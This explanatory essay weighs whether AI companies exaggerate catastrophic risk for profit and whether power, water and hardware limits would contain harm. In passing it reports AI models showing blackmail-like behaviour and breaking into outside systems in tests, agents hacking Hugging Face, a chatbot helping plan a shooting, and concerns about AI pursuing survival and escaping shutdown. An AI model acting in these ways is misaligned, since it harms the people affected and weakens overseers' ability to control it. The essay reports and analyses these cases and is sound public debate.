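# Is AI risk mainly marketing? The case that AI companies exaggerate the danger and that power, water and hardware would contain it

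## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

For more than a decade, some people who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it could do enormous harm, even cause human extinction. Some sceptics think the companies that sell AI exaggerate the danger because doing so helps them. Others think AI could never do what the warnings describe, or that its dependence on chips, electricity and cooling water would limit any harm.

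The dispute reached a very large public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why on the social platform X. He had worked in the industry for three years, starting at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much better than people at almost every intellectual task. He called their safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure the researchers work under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He also said that private companies should not decide on their own to pursue superintelligence. Forlini (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views within two days.

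The most widely shared sentence was Coxon's report that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". He added that this was no marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both, along with a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate about future systems. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also called the risk from current models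 low.

Critics replied within days that this was a sales pitch. They argued that talk of extinction raises the companies' valuations and invites regulation that would favour the leading firms. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour called such talk "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and spreads the exaggerated claims made for a technology.

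### Three arguments against the warnings

The replies run together several lines of thought that need separating, because the evidence that bears on one often has no bearing on another. The marketing argument is about motive:

1. AI companies profit when people believe that AI is dangerous, since a dangerous technology looks like a powerful one, and worth investing in.
2. That profit explains why people at these companies talk of danger.
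3. Talk that profit explains is no evidence of danger, and there is no other good evidence.
4. So the danger is unreal.

Critics seldom state the third step, but the conclusion does not follow without it, since a fire-alarm salesman profits from fear of fire even though fire is a real danger. Even with the third step, the premises support at most the claim that nobody has given a good reason to believe in the danger, which is weaker than the claim that the danger is unreal. Some critics accordingly stop earlier in the argument. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, holds that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, whether or not its author intends the advertisement, and allows that the risks can be real. He defends the first premise and a mild version of the second.

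The incapacity argument is about what AI is and can do:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would need aims that conflict with people's, the ability to pursue them against resistance, and physical means of acting on the world.
2. AI systems lack at least one of these, and foreseeable progress will not supply it.
3. So AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

The argument that AI is dangerous fails if any one of its conditions is missing, and the critics disagree about which one is. Seymour thinks a large language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind today's chatbots, has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) disputes the ability instead, arguing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough.

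The containment argument grants, at least for the sake of discussion, that an AI system might try to do harm:

1. No AI system can come into being, or go on working, without chips, electricity and cooling, which often takes water.
2. These things are scarce, and people own and operate them.
3. Scarcity therefore limits how capable and how numerous AI systems can become, and the owners can cut off any system that does harm.
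4. So harm would stop short of catastrophe.

The argument relies on two safeguards. The first is scarcity of power, water and hardware, which would limit AI even if nobody were paying attention. The second is that humans own the machines and can turn them off, which helps only if somebody notices the harm, can find the machines responsible, and wants to act. Figures on power stations and chip factories can be used to test the first safeguard but are little help with the second.

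A person can hold any one of these arguments and reject the other two. Companies may exaggerate a real danger, or sincerely believe in one that doesn't exist. An AI system with hostile aims might still be easy to unplug. But if the incapacity argument succeeds, it supplies much of what the marketing argument lacks, which is a reason to think that the companies' warnings have no good evidence behind them. The marketing argument doesn't support the incapacity argument in return, because a company's motives don't affect what its product can do.

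### Who holds which

Newport clearly makes the incapacity claim without the marketing claim. He allows that OpenAI's interest in a stock market listing may have played some part in its conduct, but conversations with people connected to the companies have persuaded him that their belief in superintelligence is genuine, and he thinks it makes them reckless. He expects that recklessness to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Ioan Marc Jones (2026) takes nearly the opposite position in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug. Jones treats the predictions of extinction as self-promotion and finds no evidence behind them, yet counts AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure as a serious risk, and complains that hype makes such risks harder to take seriously.

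Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry, fits none of the three arguments neatly. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects extinction by 2030 and complains that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligence with a motive to annihilate humanity would do it. He thinks a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer, but also that at least some of them believe what they say and that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. In October he warned that AI would cost human lives and that companies could not be left to regulate themselves, as Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

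Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, argues both that warnings about AI are marketing and that AI lacks the capacities they describe. *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (Marx, 2026) argues that stories of AI turning on its makers flatter the products and draw regulators away from present harms towards scenarios that will never happen. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Not every critic of the industry dismisses existential risk, however. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which Jacobin published eight days before it published Seymour's essay, argues for curbing the industry's power precisely because AI poses existential risks.

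Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, makes the fullest academic case for incapacity and containment together in his paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He argues that AI has no autonomy, that programmers can correct its faults, and that it would need its own robots, power source and infrastructure to escape human control. His explanation for the fear of AI has little to do with profit. He told Georgia Tech that computer scientists are absorbed in AI's mechanisms, overwhelmed by its success, and poor judges of its social implications.

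Marx and Mueller both think the extinction warnings are mistaken, but they disagree about data centres. Mueller gives AI's need for power and infrastructure as one of the reasons not to fear it, while Marx sees that need as a growing harm in itself. Natasha Lennard likewise lists data centres among the harms that apocalyptic talk encourages people to ignore, in Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. The two views are compatible up to a point, since data centres can do damage as they expand and still hit a limit, but they differ on how firm that limit is. Marx observes in Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026) that some AI companies built gas plants on site after failing to get connections to the local electricity grid. If that is typical, power shortages raise companies' costs and lead them to pollute their neighbours' air, but restrain AI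 less than the containment argument requires. A critic who wants to use both points needs to explain where the expansion would stop.

### Catastrophe, extinction and how harm might come about

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage, whether or not it threatens humanity's survival. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its own future. Writers on all sides blur the two. Jones calls the existential threat very real "even if not dystopian or apocalyptic", and the summary above Lovely's article includes extreme disruption of the labour market among existential risks. Neither usage fits the narrower definition, and readers who miss this will see agreement or disagreement where there is none.

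California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, the harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human intervention; and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. SB 53 remains in force, and New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

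Extinction would kill some eight billion people, more than a hundred million times the Californian threshold of fifty, and much of the September quarrel overlooked this difference. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about everyone dying, and so was Marcus in his rebuttal. An argument that defeats their claim may not rule out harm at the Californian threshold, and a critic who asserts that AI cannot cause a *catastrophe* has to prove far more than one who doubts extinction. Equally, evidence that AI could help to kill a few hundred people is not evidence for a 10% chance of extinction.

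Harm can also come about in different ways. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Marx gives a case well below the legal threshold: the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which the attacker killed eight people after months of planning with ChatGPT's help. An accident is unintended harm that those responsible can correct, once they notice it, by fixing or withdrawing the system. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against the wishes of those responsible and that they cannot easily correct. Whether an event is an accident or a loss of control depends on how correction goes, so people can describe the same event as either. When AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in an OpenAI experiment hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Newport saw plain negligence by the people who had removed the agents'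 restrictions, while others described it as rogue AI.

These distinctions matter especially to the incapacity argument, which starts from the premise that a catastrophe requires an AI system with hostile aims. Misuse does not require one, because the user supplies the aims and perhaps does the physical work as well. In *ASI existential risk*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He thinks the deeper danger lies in the power such a system would confer and in how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. Misuse also matters to the containment argument, since the person able to shut the system down may be the one who wants the harm.

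### Training, running and the units of energy

Training is the one-off, very large computation that produces a model. Its result is a file of numbers called the weights, which determine how the model responds to a user's input. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to do work such as answering a question or writing a program. A shortage of chips may prevent a company from training a larger model next year, but it does not remove a model that already exists, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them like any other file. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

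Most large-scale training and running of AI models takes place in data centres, buildings that house many thousands of chips together with their power supply and cooling. Engineers call the amount of calculation compute, and count it either in chips or in individual arithmetical operations. SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The two definitions can differ because a model's capability also depends on factors other than compute, such as algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. If this efficiency doubles, half as many chips can do the same job in the same time.

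Electricity figures come in two units that news reports often confuse. Watts measure power, the rate at which a machine uses energy, and watt-hours measure the total energy it uses over a period. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for three hours uses 3,000 watt-hours, or 3 kilowatt-hours. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts (100 million watts) uses 2,400 megawatt-hours in a day and 876,000 in a year. Whether a grid can supply a new data centre depends mainly on watts, because the power must be available whenever the chips are working. The energy a finished model uses to answer one question is measured in watt-hours, and it can be very small even when the data centre draws as much power as a town.

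## How warnings of catastrophe could profit an AI company

Lee Vinsel introduced the word criti-hype in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a phrase Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin. Vinsel originally aimed the word at academics, journalists and film-makers outside the industry, not at companies. A critic who warns that a social network can steer its users' minds, for instance, repeats what the network's sales staff tell advertisers. The critic's mistake gives the company free publicity, though nobody planned it.

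The target of this criticism soon changed. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, so some of the people warning about AI were now also selling it. Vice's technology podcast applied Vinsel's essay to talk of AI firing nuclear missiles or turning everyone into paperclips, and said people make such claims when they have something to sell.

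When applied to people who work in the industry, the word suggests self-interest as well as error. Seymour mostly alleges error, since he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction. The dates count against that view. The mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed. Seymour himself writes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI. The companies adopted the story from people who had no AI to sell, though they have since done a great deal to spread it.

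### Danger as proof of power

The simplest account of what they gain is that a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. Serazio's version in Fortune is the clearest. The most valuable companies in history, he argues, need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and nothing could be more powerful than a technology that might end the human race. Customers can draw the same inference on a smaller scale: an AI that could wipe out civilisation can surely deal with their email. Set out in steps, the mechanism is this:

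1. A company warns that its product may become powerful enough to kill everyone.
2. People who believe the warning conclude that the product is, or soon will be, extraordinarily capable.
3. Investors pay more for a share of the company, and customers pay more for the product.
4. The danger itself does not put them off.

Critics rarely spell out the fourth step, which is stronger than it looks. A chance of extinction gives an investor no reason to prefer bonds or a house to shares, because if she expects to die, she has little use for any of them. But a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that costs billions, would leave plenty of people alive to sue the company or ban its product. So if the mechanism works at all, it should work better for warnings of extinction than for warnings of harm at the Californian threshold.

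Seymour adds that the risk can justify the company's existence, because if dangerous AI is coming anyway, conscientious people had better build it before reckless ones do. Anthropic's founders come close to this argument in their letter to prospective shareholders. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes them saying that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they founded the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Marx argues more bluntly that stories of rogue agents and civilisational disaster get into the press and impress investors.

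Most of the evidence that any of this happens is about timing. Serazio points out that the open letter of March 2023, which called for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems, came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, accept that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that the warnings caused the rise. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could have caused both the investment and the warnings, by showing investors a product and frightening people who had thought about where such products might lead. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment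 in OpenAI in January 2023, before either of that year's famous warnings. Meta has spent huge sums even though Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, played down speculative predictions about AI.

Serazio's own research gives a further reason to doubt that the warnings are meant to attract customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes show AI organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter and handling a eulogy. Companies seem to promise help with ordinary life when they pay to reach the public. This does not refute Serazio, because a company can boast of its technology's power in executives' interviews and still use its advertisements to reassure people. But anyone who calls the warnings advertising has to explain why they differ so much from the companies'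 commercials.

### What investors did in September 2026

Share prices offer a rough test of whether such warnings are profitable. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in the development of more capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by Monday morning in New York, the chipmaker Nvidia had fallen more than 3%, Intel, AMD and Marvell had fallen between 5% and 6%, and an index of chip companies had fallen almost 6%. Alphabet, Google's parent, rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell 1.6%. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 1% that day.

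Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If progress slows, the companies that buy chips can stop building data centres and collect returns on what they already own, while the companies that sell chips lose orders. On that reading, investors were pricing next year's spending and hardly considered how powerful or dangerous AI is. The timing fits that reading, since Coxon's post had been public since the previous Tuesday, but Roytburg dates the debate's arrival on Wall Street to the Monday after Amodei's call.

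Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in September, so the closest substitute for their share prices is that of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors. It fell 10% in Tokyo that Monday, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese report that relays CNBC. People who think alarm raises valuations would not have predicted that fall. But a call to slow down suggests both that AI is dangerous and that companies may sell less of it, and the second could lower a share price even if the first would have raised it. Other market conditions may also have contributed, since oil was above $108 a barrel that morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and traders expected a rise in interest rates.

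Private share trading weakly supports the critics. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that deals in existing shares in July 2026 implied a value of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic is the company more closely associated with warnings, and they had plainly not ruined it. However, hardly anyone was willing to sell at the time, so a few eager buyers set the price, which may be a poor guide to what most investors think. Anthropic's business was also growing fast, with third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before.

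### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. If warnings of catastrophe help sell shares, one might expect to find them in a prospectus, and reporters did. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. The company also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlighted a statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover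 the loss from a catastrophic accident.

Risk factors are weak evidence of a sales pitch, though. American law requires them, and shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so its lawyers have good reason to be exhaustive. The section's length shows little either. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words by Axios's count, but the section from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that nobody expects to cause a catastrophe, ran to 50,400, while Meta's had been 15,600.

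A better guide is what a company emphasizes in the parts of a prospectus where it has some choice. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of aligning its models as routine, and played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. Nolan, however, thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever to come from a company going public. Both can be right, because Anthropic's language was extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with that of employees such as Hubinger. A company that believed talk of extinction raised its share price would be unlikely to tone it down for the people about to buy the shares.

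One passage in Mowshowitz's summary helps the critics more. As he reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. A few weeks earlier, Coxon had named self-improving AI as the danger. The company is asking shareholders to fund the same capability that frightens employees, as one would expect if Serazio is right. But this overlap would also exist if the danger were real, because a system able to improve itself would be both valuable and hard to control.

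Serazio's mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured it here. The price movements of September and the prospectus of October are compatible with warnings that raise a company's value, lower it or leave it unchanged. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to randomly assign investors or customers to see otherwise identical companies with or without a warning of catastrophe, then compare what they would pay.

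### Two opposite charges of regulatory capture

Critics also say that AI companies profit from warnings indirectly, through the law. Regulatory capture means rules shaped to suit the companies they should restrain. People with very different politics accuse AI companies of it, but they mean different things by the term.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that warnings bring *weaker* rules. In 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes and threatened the companies' profits. He argues that by talking about the end of civilisation, executives made those problems look small and presented themselves as the only people able to control what they had built. He notes that the European Commission's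 documents of 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it.

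David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the opposite complaint in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he thought were harming start-ups. In his account, warnings lead to heavier rules, and the company profits because complying with them hurts its smaller competitors more. If complying with a law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half.

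If Kayser-Bril is right, companies that warn of catastrophe should resist binding laws and praise voluntary commitments. If Sacks is right, they should lobby for strict laws, preferably ones that also apply to small firms. Both predictions can be checked against the companies' lobbying.

The clearest comparison comes from California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have made them liable for catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, although OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic also publicly opposed the bill, which was true in July 2024, when the company asked for substantial changes. After lawmakers made some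 of them, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

For most of the industry, this fits Kayser-Bril's account better than Sacks's. Companies that had warned of extinction fought a bill about catastrophe that came within a signature of becoming law. Anthropic's record is mixed. One reason for suspicion is that SB 53 turned into law much of what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily, so it added little burden. Another is that Anthropic supported this weaker bill more readily than SB 1047. But SB 53 is poorly suited to crushing start-ups, because it applies only to very large training runs and reserves its heavier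 duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 was also limited to very costly models. Its opponents worried more about its effect on open-weight developers, the best known of which was Meta, because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

Kayser-Bril's best evidence comes from Europe, but so does the biggest difficulty for his argument. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported, citing documents he had obtained from the Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied the previous year against treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. Asking for a law nobody has written while resisting one that legislators are about to pass is the behavior Kayser-Bril describes. Yet OpenAI did that lobbying in 2022, before the extinction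 statement, so it evidently did not need warnings of extinction to do it. The Act that emerged in 2024 kept its rules on discrimination and other present harms and added new duties for the most capable general-purpose models. If the warnings were meant to keep binding rules away, they failed to do so in the law he discusses, at least until von der Leyen tried to weaken it.

The industry is divided over political spending in much the same way. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Sacks's theory fits Anthropic's gift, but it does not account for the larger sum given to Leading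 the Future, which came partly from Brockman, even though OpenAI's chief executive also warns of catastrophe.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its public views on regulation and safety could also bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It still expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out. A company trying to capture its regulators would not normally choose to quarrel with the administration in power, although it could accept some harm now for a strategy that it expects to benefit from later.

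The remaining claim is that warnings turn executives into indispensable experts. They certainly have access. On 29 September 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Trump met AI executives, including Amodei, and then held a press briefing with them at the White House. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they have money and power, and that tobacco and energy companies usually did so by *minimising* the danger of their products. Kayser-Bril cites the same history and treats the AI companies' departure from it as a radically new strategy. The comparison supports either side less than it seems to. A model's ability to break into a power company's network is evidence of a skill customers may pay for, whereas lung cancer is not evidence of a cigarette's quality. Tobacco executives had no reason to boast of the harm, so their failure to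 do so doesn't show that AI executives would gain nothing by it.

Companies also cannot control how people respond to their warnings. Two days after Amodei's call, the left-wing magazine *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) concluded that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

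Some harms of AI already cost companies money. People can sue over a discriminatory hiring program, and legislators can ban a deepfake tool, but nobody can yet claim compensation for harm from a future superintelligence. If talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, it would save the companies money even if no investor or regulator believed it.

Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. They assembled it from critics who include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who sees talk of existential threat as a diversion by people heavily invested in AI companies, and the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks it lets companies pose as careful. Their reconstruction runs:

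1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. Hype about AI and investment in it increase. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation. AI companies frame that discussion around future risks. Political leaders direct their legislative proposals at possible future systems.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
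3. So it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be too. But even then the argument wouldn't show that AI is safe, because a true warning can distract people as effectively as a false one.

Swoboda and colleagues challenge the first premise by asking whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Their doubts about the investment and the executives, described above, apply here too. On framing, they observe that companies respond quickly to present embarrassments. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety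 risks. Swoboda and colleagues think this suggests that the company wants less talk of every kind of harm. It may not, because the complaint is about specific disclosures by employees, and a company can fear those while welcoming vague talk of future extinction from its chief executive.

Legislation gives them stronger evidence. Around the time he vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He objected to SB 1047 partly because it overlooked the risks of smaller, specialised models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers, though Trump revoked it in January 2025. So in California, at least, politicians heard a good deal about catastrophe and still passed laws about present harms.

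They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not a fixed quantity. They cite Grunewald (2023), who found that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown while existential risk became a popular subject, and that organisations working on present harms were still receiving funds. They concede that some trade-off could exist, since money spent on cleaning biased training data is not available for other precautions. Grunewald's evidence lacks a comparison, because interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

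Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 and reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, focused on its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about different dangers. If the catastrophic headlines were distracting, the people who read them should have worried less about immediate harms such as bias.

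The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not change their concern about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is the best evidence available on the version of the argument that concerns public opinion, and it goes against the critics. It is less relevant to governments. A reader can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less to examine hiring software. A few headlines in a survey also cannot reproduce the effect of three years of interviews and open letters.

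Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, so their experiment does not test Branko Marcetic's complaint in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He argues that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged armies and hospitals to use systems that are not ready, and has made people who do not know the technology more willing to accept its wrong answers. A doctor who has heard that AI may soon outwit humanity could worry about bias as much as ever and still be slower to question an AI's diagnosis. Testing Marcetic's claim would require measuring how much people trust AI's answers.

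## Who gives the warnings, and what their interests prove

The marketing argument depends on people warning of catastrophe because it makes them money. Even if the warnings do bring in money, people may give them for other reasons. If profit explains the warnings, one would expect them to begin when somebody had AI to sell, and to become rare where giving them loses money.

### Warnings older than the companies

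The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, predicted an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

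Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, reached the same worry after setting out to hasten the arrival of superintelligence. In 2000 he founded a nonprofit to do this, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Within a few years he had concluded that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe, and the institute changed its purpose. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought such arguments to a wide public in 2014. That same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others warned that AI's long-term effect would depend on "whether it can be controlled at all" (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real*, 2025).

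*AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* (Grace, 2026) is a first-hand account of those years. Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research project AI Impacts, tried to contact Yudkowsky in 2008 to ask for a better explanation of why AI risk deserved anyone's time. In 2009 she went to stay with the people who were worried about it, and found about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and many more who commented on blogs. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Even in 2014, she recalls, most people around her thought the danger was at least a decade off, further away than anyone promoting a product would have put it, and they disagreed about whether that made it futile to start work.

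Grace shares the worry about AI risk, but the dates are public and can be checked. One reader who replied to her accepted that chief executives had not invented the idea, but asked whether they now use it to promote their products without sounding self-serving. The same reader also suggested an explanation that doesn't assume cynical motives, which is that people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to found AI companies.

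The founders' histories fit that explanation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares quote that line in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book. They point out that when Altman addressed Congress in May 2023, he spoke of privacy, disinformation and economic effects but left out the threat of extinction. He signed the extinction statement two weeks later. An executive who relied on fear of extinction to impress powerful people would be unlikely to omit it in front of senators. However, choosing which audience hears a message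 is also a common marketing practice.

### People with little to sell

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could talk about the danger without considering the effect on the company. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, is, like Hinton, among the most cited scientists alive. He worries that an AI system given a goal will form subgoals of its own, and he calls survival the most dangerous of them. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Such a near-term forecast will damage Christiano's reputation if it proves badly wrong, so it would be a strange claim to make just for effect.

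A sceptic can answer that these people are selling something too, since alarm attracts donations, research grants and invitations to speak. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sold well. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply that safety research cannot be a significant scheme for collecting money, because humanity would gain from the work even if it turned out to be unnecessary. But useful work can also pay the people who do it, so this doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that someone with Hinton's or Christiano's abilities could earn far more by building AI than by warning against it.

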